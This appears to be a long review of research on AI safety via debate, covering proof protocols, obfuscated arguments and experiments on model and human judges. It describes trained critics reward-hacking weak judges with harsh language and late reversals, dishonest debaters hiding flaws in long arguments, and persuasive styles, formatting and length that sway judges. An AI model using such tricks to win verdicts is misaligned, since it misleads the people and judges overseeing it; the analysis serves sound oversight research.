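A study by Wells and colleagues, published earlier in 2026, gives an example of such hacking. They used Qwen3-30B, an open model, as proposer and critic, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The task was to solve the harder problems in MATH, a public collection of competition problems. In the longer of their two games, the proposer gave a solution, the critic attacked it, the proposer replied, and the critic made a final statement.

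The proposer's answers improved more with a critic than without one, but less than when the reward was based on the true answers. After about 50 training steps of the longer game, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotional language, such as calling a solution "not sufficient as a proof". In the longer game it also learned to agree with the proposer at first, then call the solution wrong in its final statement. When a copy of Qwen3-30B was the judge, the same thing happened more slowly.

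Wells and colleagues name two causes. The critic earned its reward only by getting solutions rejected, so it had no reason to concede when a solution was right. It also had the last word, so the proposer could not answer its final attack. They suggest penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a critique is unfounded, and having both sides submit their final statements at the same time. They had not yet tested either remedy, and they worry that blocking one trick may only lead to a subtler one.

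The first remedy penalizes failed attacks, so it works only as well as the judge can tell real flaws from invented ones. Simultaneous statements would prevent the late change of position. But the critic also had the last word in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, where the judge performed much better, so having the last word cannot be the whole explanation.

Wells and colleagues ran each version only once. They also admit that they worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic, so the improvement in answers is less certain than the change in the critic's behaviour.

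### Choosing the best of many answers

Training runs are expensive, so Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, used a cheaper substitute. They left the model unchanged, generated many responses and selected those most likely to win. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, for about $500 per question. A weaker open model judged each exchange with a single word, and the probability it gave to "yes" was the proposer's score.

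To imitate training, they drew n solutions at random and kept the one with the highest score. If a solution ranks k-th from the bottom in a pool of N, its chance of being the one kept is

(k ÷ N)ⁿ − ((k − 1) ÷ N)ⁿ.

The best of 50 solutions has a 2 percent chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18 percent chance when n is 10, so a larger n represents more training. The critic can be strengthened separately by selecting the critique that most lowers the proposer's score.

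The study covered 28 questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually got wrong, including programming problems, visual puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. On the programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy further on programs and puzzles but reduced it on proofs. Debate did better than giving the proposer more room to think on programs and puzzles, but worse on proofs.

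In a follow-up analysis, however, selecting the most damaging critique was hardly better than using an ordinary one, except on programming problems where the proposer could reply. Most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging the judge's scores over many of them.

Selection can help even when the winning critique is wrong in its details. In one example, a program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point on a set of branches, and it used a formula guessed from a single case. In a weak critique, the critic tried some small cases, made a mistake and concluded that the formula happened to fit them. The judge still gave the program a 59 percent chance of being right. In a stronger critique, the critic claimed that for two branches of length one the formula gives 6 when the answer is 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct answer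 is 5, so the critic had found a real failure despite miscalculating the answer.

The method also cannot find a trick that works on every question, because it selects among answers to one question at a time. The proposer in Kenton and colleagues' study found such a trick, which was to impersonate the judge. The debaters had no private reasoning, and critics often raised flaws and withdrew them in the same critique. This could make the judge doubt a real flaw when the critics found one.

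### Why the studies disagree

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Training | Training | Selection from many responses |
| Room to improve on the task | Considerable | Little, without a limit on length | Considerable |
| Limit on critiques | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs |
| Accuracy of answers | Rose and stayed near its peak | Rose | Rose with a critic on most tasks |
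| Main problem | The critic takes over without a word limit | The judge rejects right answers | A stronger critic adds almost nothing |

Kenton and colleagues attribute much of their difference from Wells and colleagues to the task. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the length of its reasoning. When most solutions are right, a critic has few real flaws to find, so more of its reward has to come from attacking correct work.

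The judges also differed. Llama 3.1 8B seemed unable to resist emotional language, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite reasoned at length before each verdict. But in Wells and colleagues' study a better judge only delayed the problem, so the difference in judges is at most part of the explanation.

The evidence is strongest for the word limit, because Kenton and colleagues saw the critic take over in their own runs without it. A limit of 768 tokens allows several hundred words, far more than their critic had. Their judge also had to rule only on the final answer, so a complaint that a proof was incomplete may have carried less weight. No one has yet changed these features one at a time in full training runs, so their relative importance is unknown.

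Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that prompting the critic was usually enough. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that training the proposer and critic together is essential. The results probably differ because a proposer in training can learn to get around a fixed critic, while selection can only choose among answers the model already gives. If so, using selection as a stand-in for training underestimates the value of training the critic.

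### Can answers improve while the judge gets worse?

Wells and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating judge might be acceptable if the developer only wants good proposals. Arcadia Alignment likewise argues that verdicts need only be informative on average. The way Wells and colleagues computed rewards helps explain how this can work. They ran eight debates on each question and compared each proposal's reward with the group's average, so a judge that became equally harsh towards all proposals would not change what the proposer learned.

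The proposing model's incentive to be correct depends on the gap between how often the judge accepts correct proposals and how often it accepts wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 90 percent of correct proposals and 60 percent of wrong ones, and the critic's attacks reduce those rates to 40 and 10 percent. The judge now rejects most correct proposals, but the gap is still 30 points, so the incentive is unchanged.

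This stops working when the critic wins almost every time. With acceptance rates of 5 and 2 percent, the gap shrinks to 3 points, which random variation in the verdicts can easily hide. That may be what happened in Kenton and colleagues' runs without word limits, where accuracy collapsed. But the judge in Wells and colleagues' study presumably still rejected wrong answers more often than right ones.

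A biased judge is also of little use outside training. If a developer ran the debate again after training to decide whether to trust an answer, the judge would reject most correct answers. The developer also couldn't tell from the rewards whether the proposals were still improving. Wells and colleagues note that periodically checking the verdicts on questions with known answers would reveal the decline, provided the judge behaves the same way on questions nobody can check.

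## What if nobody can find the flaw in a false argument?

A critic in a debate has to show the judge where an answer goes wrong, but it may correctly judge the answer to be false without being able to find the error. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) described how a dishonest debater can cause this with an obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are wrong. Neither debater can identify those steps, so the dishonest one doesn't have to conceal them.

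### Debates about physics

Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems, including ones about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They chose judges who did well on a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

The early debates failed for simpler reasons. The researchers changed the rules to deal with each one, but the changes did not stop obfuscated arguments. Dishonest debaters gave evasive answers, so both sides had to state explicit claims, one of which became the subject of the next round. To deal with vague words, the researchers added cross-examination, in which a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate stood in for a copy of the debater. Some debaters kept returning to the same question, so the researchers deducted points for continuing a debate.

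Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for making one. To defend a false answer F, the debater picks a related statement A that both sides think is as likely to be true as false. It then makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Since F is false, exactly one of these claims is wrong, but nobody can tell which without settling A. The debater then splits each claim the same way, using new uncertain statements. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and each is equally likely to be the one that is false.

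If the judge checks only the claim that the critic picks, the critic has a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing the lie, and would need about 710 debates for an even chance of exposing it at least once. The liar wins 99.9 percent of debates and an honest debater with a sound argument wins all of them, so training would reward the two almost equally. If the judge also misjudges 1 percent of claims, the honest debater wins 99.0 percent of debates and the liar wins 98.9 percent.

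The 2018 theorem avoids this problem by assuming, as in the prime-counting game, that the critic can tell which part is false.

### Knowing that a factor exists

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. A quick test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p − 1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation does not reveal its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller-Rabin test, which refines this idea, is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Nobody has published a comparably fast way to find the factors on an ordinary computer.

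Suppose a proposer claims that a huge number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. The proposer divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that each interval contains no factor. The critic runs a primality test and knows that at least one of these claims is false. But it could pick the right interval in every round only by factoring the number, which neither side can do.

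Barnes and Christiano use a similar example with a 617-digit number, but they doubt that this lie would work. The critic could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than ruling them out with a primality test, so the failure to find one proves little. The critic had no similar explanation to offer against Barnes and Christiano's physics arguments.

### Why the judge cannot reject every long argument

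Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. One honest physics argument had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. Where the debaters reached claims simple enough to judge, they disagreed by at most a few percentage points, such as 100 percent versus 96 percent. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano think is unreasonable to expect.

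An honest critic of an obfuscated argument can say only that it must contain an error somewhere, and a dishonest critic can say the same of a correct argument. If the judge checks a few steps, they will probably all be right in both cases. A judge who rejects every argument that meets this objection will reject true conclusions along with false ones.

The judge could instead ask whether the critic would have found an error if there had been one. In the discussion below the post, Barnes calls a debate on this question the obvious next step. But a physicist may distrust an argument only because similar approaches have turned out badly before, which is hard to prove to someone without that experience.

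Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking random steps would reveal an error whenever the conclusion is false. This holds if the argument is short, or if it is robust enough that only many errors together could overturn it. In complexity theory terms, debaters with realistic computing power could then settle problems in MA instead of PSPACE. For problems in MA, a helper can write out a complete proof that a checker can verify quickly using random choices.

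It is unclear how often obfuscated arguments would arise between AI models. The evidence comes from a small set of physics questions, and the researchers did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes accepts that the recipe may not work for every false claim. The honest debaters might also have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Irving adds that later experiments on supervision have been too limited to detect the problem.

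### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a protocol in which the critic does not have to find the flaw. The proposer, called the prover, splits its claim into parts, and the critic, called the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. The prover then has to show that an estimate is wrong. The researchers compare this to code review, where a reviewer may be unable to find a bug but can tell where bugs are likely and ask for more tests.

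The protocol works as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability for each answer. The higher the probability of the prover's answer, the larger the small initial reward it can expect.
2. The prover says whether the estimate for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into smaller ones.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
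4. These new probabilities imply a probability for the current claim. If it differs from the earlier estimate in the direction the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
5. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that claim.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge rules on the last claim. The prover gains or loses the gap between the ruling and the estimate, depending on whether it named the right direction.

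The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes grow by a fixed factor, ρ, each round, so an estimator that gives a dishonest estimate early and is caught later loses more than it gained.

Suppose an answer depends on ten steps with ten parts each, and all 100 parts must be true. One part is false, so the answer is too, but neither side knows which one. The estimator gives the answer a 0 percent chance of being true. It gives each step a 90 percent chance, because exactly one of the ten is false and each is equally likely to be that one. These estimates are consistent, and the prover gains nothing from them.

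The prover then picks a step, and the estimator gives each of its ten parts a 99 percent chance. If the prover says that this is too low, it gains 0.01 when the part is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. On average it gains

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

It would also average zero by saying the estimate is too high. It therefore gains nothing by lying, even though the estimator never found the flaw.

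This works only if the estimator knows as much as the prover. Otherwise, a prover that planted the error could steer the debate to the false part, say that 99 percent is too high, and gain 0.99. Irving accepts this requirement and suggests using similar models for both roles and letting the estimator see the prover's reasoning or the information the prover was given.

### Stability

The factor ρ also limits how fragile an argument may be. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing. This must hold even if the errors tend to occur together.

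Suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. At least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong for the claim to be false. For it to be certainly false, the 60 studies would need an average chance of 25 percent of being wrong, so ρ is 4. If the claim is false, someone who checks one of the 60 at random has at least a 25 percent chance of finding an error.

| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Smallest possible ρ | Chance that one random check finds an error, if the conclusion is false |
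|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 90 studies agree | 15 | 4 | At least 1 in 4 |
| 50 of 99 studies agree | 1 | 50 | At least 1 in 50 |
| A proof needs all 1,000 steps | 1 | 1,000 | At least 1 in 1,000 |

### What the theorems guarantee

Completeness means that an honest prover can win. If the prover can answer every smaller claim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable, it can expect a reward of at least

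1 ÷ ρ^(d + 1),

where d is the number of times the debate splits a claim. With ρ equal to 4 and two rounds of splitting, this is 1/64, or about 0.0156. The guarantee holds however the estimator plays.

Soundness means that dishonesty does not pay. For any strategy the prover might use, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to

share of questions answered correctly ÷ ρ^(d + 1) + η,

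where η is an error that the estimator can reduce by using more computing power. In the same example, a prover that is right 80 percent of the time can get at most 0.0125 + η. Soundness does not require stable arguments, so a false argument cannot win on average by being fragile.

Together, the two results mean that a prover does best by answering almost every question correctly. They apply to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then finds its best reply. To approximate this in training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update.

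The soundness result covers average rewards over many questions, so the judge could still reward a wrong answer in a particular debate. The estimator may also need a lot of computation. The bound on that computation grows with q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split, so using ten parts instead of five multiplies the bound by about 65,000.

The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists, not that ordinary training would find it. The proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting estimates that the prover could tell apart from the truth, but this procedure needs the true answers at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could run it in practice.

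The first version of the main theorem, from 2025, had an error in its definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and joined the paper as authors for the July 2026 version.

### Which true arguments are excluded

The 100-part argument shows why completeness needs stability. If all the parts are now true, and both the prover and the estimator are honest, the prover earns 1/64, or 0.0156. But the estimator can give the same probabilities as before and claim that one unknown part is false. Its estimates are again consistent with one another, and the last one is wrong by only 0.01. The prover then earns only 0.01, so the estimator does better by lying.

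Setting ρ to 100 would cover any argument with 100 parts, but the honest prover's guaranteed reward would shrink to one in a million. Setting ρ to 10 would be enough for this argument, because each split has ten parts, but the debate would still be no more efficient than checking parts at random. The protocol saves work only when ρ is much smaller than the number of parts in each split.

The protocol therefore excludes mathematical proofs in which one wrong step is fatal, as well as other long chains of reasoning without independent support. Barnes points out that it does not solve the examples in the original post, where the difficulty was to accept sound but fragile arguments without also accepting obfuscated ones. The protocol prevents false arguments from winning by rejecting both kinds.

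This matters less if a more stable argument for the same conclusion usually exists, since the prover needs only one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, so that a computer can check them, and leave the judge to assess empirical evidence. Like Chen and colleagues, they argue that people should distrust a conclusion that depends on every uncertain judgement being right. This argument is again less convincing for contracts and computer programs.

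More evidence does not always make an argument safer. The 2025 version of the theory derived stability from independent pieces of evidence, but Brown-Cohen and Irving left open how a judge could tell whether evidence is independent. Sixty studies that used the same faulty blood test could all be wrong. According to a calculation in the online note *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, even slight correlation between errors limits how much extra evidence helps. The corrected definition allows for shared errors, but a prover still needs to know how likely they are.

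### A simpler protocol with the same limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler way to handle stable arguments. The prover splits its claim into parts and says which are true. The critic can then calculate from the argument's structure whether it is too fragile, without knowing which parts are actually true. If it is too fragile, the prover loses. Otherwise, the critic chooses a part at random, giving more weight to parts that matter more, and the debate continues on that part. After d rounds, the judge rules on the last claim.

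If the prover's original answer is false, this procedure catches it with a probability of at least

1 ÷ ρ^d.

If ρ is 4 and a debate lasts three rounds, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, so about 293 debates would catch it with 99 percent probability. If each round splits a claim into 99 parts, checking every part would take about 970,000 judgements.

This guarantee applies to each question separately, unlike the earlier one. Honest play is also a dominant strategy (the best choice whatever the other side does), so the critic need not adapt to a particular prover. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

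They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking for answers to questions. The critic and judge together must then consult a number of judgements that grows in proportion to ρ^d. For a 1,000-step proof in which each step needs a separate human judgement, that is roughly 1,000 judgements, although the critic might predict most of them instead of asking a person. To avoid this limit, a protocol would need to know something about how people reach their judgements. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could read the mind's "code" the way some mathematical proof systems use a program's code.

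Chen and colleagues, whose single-model method has a similar requirement, suggest meeting it by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with random mistakes but does little if everyone misunderstands the question in the same way.

These results support the condition that Barnes and Christiano proposed in 2020, that random checks should be able to find an error. They also define the condition exactly and show what it requires. They do not show how many of the questions people care about have arguments that meet it.

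### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou tried to train models with prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions used in earlier debate experiments. Each debate began with the claim that a particular option was the right answer. The prover and estimator were separate copies of the one-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Two stronger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged by majority vote over several checks.

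Training lasted up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question in each. The estimator learned after every iteration by reducing its Brier penalty, measured against the judge's verdicts. Reinforcement learning updated the prover only after every fifth iteration, rewarding it for finding claims where the estimator was wrong and for splitting claims in ways that led to correct answers.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and its Brier penalty kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far it had moved from the original model stayed almost flat.

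Guan and Hou also tried models with three and eight billion parameters, but the estimates still fluctuated and the provers' rewards stayed near zero. The largest model took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's smaller claims were barely related to the original one, and the estimator put every claim near 50 percent even though it could read the passage.

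Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can teach, and call it structural rather than a matter of scale. Their evidence is too weak for this conclusion. The prover received at most 20 updates in 100 iterations and barely changed, so the experiment shows little about how its incentives would affect its behavior. The larger models were still small by current standards and had only slightly more training. Guan and Hou themselves list model size and computing power among the limitations.

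The judge was another problem. The theory assumes that it rules correctly on the final claims, but the rewards in this experiment were noisy and only weakly related to correctness. Poor splitting by the prover probably worsened the verdicts the estimator had to learn from, because a vague claim that does not follow from the original one is hard for any judge to assess.

The training also differed from the theory because the estimator learned directly from labels on the smaller claims instead of from a reward opposite to the prover's, and the prover's reward included goals that are not in the original protocol. Completeness assumes that the prover can split a claim into stable parts that it can answer. These provers often could not, so the theorem did not guarantee them a positive reward, and their poor results do not contradict it.

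The experiment shows that the protocol requires skills that small models may lack. A prover has to be able to write coherent smaller claims, and an estimator has to be able to assess them, before either can learn from the rewards. Better incentives cannot make up for missing skills if the models almost never produce a debate worth rewarding.

Guan and Hou did not test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation. Their debates were short, and they did not include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws or measure how often such arguments arose. They say their results do not refute the protocol. They propose first making the judge's verdicts reliable, then collecting well-formed splits and training the estimator alone on them. They would test the protocol on long arguments with hidden errors only once joint training works.

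## Which of the judge's biases can decide a debate?

Most theorems about debate assume that the judge rules correctly on the last claim, or at least that its errors are random. Real judges also err in predictable ways, and a debater can learn to cause those errors. The pattern of a judge's errors can therefore matter more than their number.

### Random and systematic errors

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a judge's error systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. An error is random if it is equally likely for any two responses that are equally right or wrong.

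Suppose two judges are each right 70 percent of the time. One has a 30 percent chance of error on every verdict. The other is always right on 70 of 100 questions and always wrong on the other 30. The table shows how often the majority verdict is right when each judge decides the same question repeatedly.

| Verdicts per question | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
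| 9 | 90% | 70% |
| 25 | 98% | 70% |

Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict can increase the error rate. If a judge errs 60 percent of the time on some type of question, the majority of nine independent verdicts will be wrong 73 percent of the time.

Training widens the difference between a judge's random errors and its biases. If a judge errs at random but still rewards right answers more often than wrong ones, its errors only slow learning. But if a judge accepts any answer that claims to have checked every step, a model that discovers this can add the claim to all its answers, so a judging error that was rare before training becomes common.

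*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck, 2026) tested both kinds of error on arithmetic tasks. When the reward consistently rejected certain right answers, the effect was much like that of random noise. When it consistently accepted certain wrong answers, some models stopped improving early and others collapsed. The overall error rate did not determine which happened. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is more optimistic about noisy rewards, but notes that the errors of model judges are neither uniform nor independent.

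### Persuasive styles in detective stories

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a debater's style can sway people. For each of four short detective stories, one language model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent character whom readers of the story had most suspected. Each gave an opening account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal, and neither could invent evidence. The human judges read only the debate.

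Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 in which one side's argument and rebuttal used a style meant to exploit a bias:

- Anchoring: the debater keeps returning to one fact from its opening and measures everything else against it.
- Fallacies: the debater uses bad reasoning, such as a false choice between two explanations.
- Jargon: the debater describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms.
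- Verbosity: the debater adds another supporting reason, with its own facts.

The study, from October 2026, had 369 participants, who each judged one debate. They chose the first speaker 66.9 percent of the time when that speaker used one of these styles, and 49.7 percent when the opponent did. Half the difference gives the average shift towards the manipulated side:

(66.9 − 49.7) ÷ 2 = 8.6 percentage points.

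The 95 percent confidence interval is 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates by style were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. Only 72 to 76 people saw each style, so none of these estimates was statistically significant alone. The verbose debaters also offered more relevant evidence, so moving towards them may have been rational.

The comparison with ordinary debates is less clear. People chose the first speaker in 70.8 percent of ordinary debates, slightly more often than when that speaker used a manipulative style. Only 72 people judged ordinary debates, so the difference may be due to chance. Participants were also right only about 52 percent of the time overall, so many may have had no firm opinion for the speaker's style to change.

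Speaking order seemed to matter more than style. People were right 63 percent of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 percent when that debater spoke second. However, each story used only one speaking order, and the two stories in which that debater went first may have been easier.

Recognising a manipulation gave people limited protection. The 30 percent who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others, but they were no more accurate about the culprit. People also reported biased debating in 49 percent of the debates that had no manipulation.

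Paying attention to physical evidence may help judges. In the necklace story, the thief's high heels had left marks in the carpet. Among people who explained their verdict, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. Several of those 16 suspected a colonel because his suit had large pockets. In the quarterback story, though, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

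### What people and models had in common

Liu and colleagues also showed every debate to six models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5.4. They kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version. The result for people therefore comes from debates selected because they swayed a model, so it may overstate the effect of such styles in general.

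The selection also prevents a fair measurement of the models' own susceptibility, though the models differed widely. For each model, 32 of the final debates had the manipulation on the side it had rejected in the ordinary version. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to that side in 24 of these, GPT-5.4 in 23 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in only 4.

The researchers had planned to compare people with models but dropped the analysis. Their data suggest that text chosen to sway models tends to sway people too, but don't show which of the four biases people and models share. Speaking order may affect the two differently, though four stories are too few to settle this. In the ordinary debates, people mostly chose the first speaker, while the models did so in only 9 of 24 verdicts.

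The study included no debate in which both sides used the same style. If two copies of a model both learned to use jargon, the advantage might cancel out, unless jargon is more useful for hiding a false claim than for defending a true one. The debaters were also following instructions, so the study does not show whether training would produce these styles.

### Length, formatting and position

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured several biases in model judges, using pairs of responses that deserved a tie. The score for each bias is the share of verdicts for the response with a given feature minus the share for the other response. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the judge always prefers the response with the feature.

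| Judge | Formatted over plain text | Longer over shorter text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting here means markdown, the codes that produce headings, bold type and lists. Easier reading does not fully explain why the judges favored it. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57 percent of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73 to 97 percent of the time.

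The preference for length varied by judge, so a word limit on critics may matter much more with some judges than with others. When the shorter response was incomplete, each of the five judges preferred the complete one at least 88 percent of the time.

Position had almost no effect, with scores of 0.04 or less. But this test used two identical responses, which a judge can easily call a tie. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested models that judge both images and text by reversing the order of different responses. Some judges were much more sensitive to order than others, and length swayed the judges more than order did. Soumik's judges are also several generations old, so the pattern matters more than the exact scores.

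A developer can cancel a judge's position bias by asking for two verdicts, the second with the order reversed. This works for two separate answers, but not for a proposer and a critic, because the critic has to respond to what the proposer wrote.

### Confident tone and familiar text

There is less direct evidence about tone. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists sentiment among the features that earlier work found sway model judges. Zhou cites a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues in which both people and models of their preferences favoured convincingly written responses over correct ones. The emotional critic that Wells and colleagues trained is an example of how a debater can exploit a judge's response to tone.

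*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that people without expertise can partly judge an expert's trustworthiness from tone, confidence and crispness. It asks whether AI models give similar signals. Rewarding a model for winning verdicts would tend to destroy such signals, because the model gains by sounding confident whether or not it is right.

*MM-JudgeBias* found that model judges also tend to give their own text higher scores. This may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than a preference for their own text. A judge that got a question wrong is likely to be unsure about it, and may also pick other models' wrong answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses those picks as a baseline and finds that judges' apparent preference for their own answers often disappears.

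In a debate between two copies of the same model, a judge's preference for familiar writing should help neither side. That preference could decide a debate between different models if one is related to the judge. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) tries to reduce the bias by altering responses to make it harder for the judge to recognise its own. Changing the style does not help if an answer appeals to the judge because the judge would have made the same mistake.

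### When the judge sees an answer first

A judge can also lean towards an answer just because someone has proposed it. Zhou calls this anchoring, though here the anchor is the proposed answer rather than a fact from a debater's opening.

In Zhou's experiment on school mathematics, a model trained by self-play, judging its own answers and learning to prefer those it had accepted. Acceptance rose from 72 to 94 percent, but accuracy did not improve. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were neatly written but contained arithmetic errors. They were shorter on average than before, so a preference for longer answers does not explain the rise in acceptance.

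Zhou then changed only the judge's instructions, using a sample of 128 questions. A judge told to recalculate the answer and reject it if unsure still accepted 71.9 percent of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, with the proposed answer still visible, it accepted 1.2 percent. The judge could solve about 93 percent of the problems by itself, but it mostly failed to use that ability when shown an answer.

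Committing first works because the judge then accepts a wrong answer only if it independently makes the same mistake. Therefore

share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy on those problems.

For a judge that is right 93 percent of the time, the limit is 7 percent. The 71.9 percent under the recalculation prompt is far above that limit, which implies that the proposed answer influenced the judge's own calculation.

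The same formula shows that the remedy needs a judge able to attempt the task. If the judge can solve only 30 percent of the problems, the limit is 70 percent, which offers little protection. The judge would also reject most right answers, because it could not reproduce them. Zhou observed this with programs, choosing the judge's favourite of 16 attempts at each problem. A small 1.7-billion-parameter judge's approval rate for these favourites was 58.8 percentage points higher than the rate at which they passed their tests, and committing first widened the gap to 63.7 points. For an eight-billion-parameter judge, committing first narrowed the gap from 37.8 to 22.7 points.

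Zhou also trained a model with a judge that solved each math problem without seeing the proposed answer. This stopped the model from hacking the judge, which accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in three runs, but the model's accuracy hardly changed. The method also requires answers that can exactly match the judge's own, which rules out essays and most advice.

Debate might extend the remedy to harder tasks. In the prime-counting game, the judge cannot count all the primes but can work out whether 49 is prime before hearing what either side says about it. Zhou did not test debate, so it is unclear whether this would work with real arguments.

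### When an opponent reduces a bias

People defer to a proposed answer too. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, questioned a language model and then answered again. They knew the model was usually right, and it was right on three of each person's four questions. Half also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it.

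Reading both arguments made people defer less to the model. Their average shift towards its answer would take someone from 50 to 74 percent confidence in it, compared with 83 percent for people who had not read the arguments. In an exploratory analysis, this helped when the model was wrong, but it did not significantly improve accuracy overall. People who read both arguments were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for those who had not and 75 percent for the model alone. The stated confidence of people who read both arguments was also a worse guide to whether they were right, with an average Brier penalty of 0.376 compared with 0.329.

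An opposing argument therefore makes people less inclined to accept the first answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. This study used a model from 2023, and neither argument replied to the other, so a full debate might do better. Letting people investigate for themselves does not reliably solve the problem. In a second study, participants who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

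An opponent can also make a bias worse. If a judge favours long responses, both sides have a reason to write more. If it treats an objection as evidence in itself, a critic can mislead it about a proposal it would have judged fairly on its own. In general, an opponent is most likely to help when the bias favours whichever answer the judge saw first, and to hurt when only the opponent can exploit the bias. Soumik cites work by Ma and colleagues in which adding perspectives amplified some biases of model judges.

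### Several judges, better instructions and trained judges

Adding judges helps if their errors are independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine model judges provided only as much information as about 2.2 independent votes. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member, and no way of weighting the votes could recover the missing information.

Zhou's explanation is that if all the judges respond to the same signs of plausibility, an answer that looks plausible enough will pass any vote in which an extra approval never counts against it. Training against a panel of three judges raised the share of wrong answers accepted by all three from 41.2 to 73.3 percent, and a larger judge not used in the training accepted 85 percent of them, up from 56.

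UK AISI proposes studying whether it helps to pool human judges' verdicts, weight them by confidence, or give the judges time to reflect and discuss. Weighting by confidence works only if more confident judges are right more often. In the detective debates, the most confident participants were right less than half the time.

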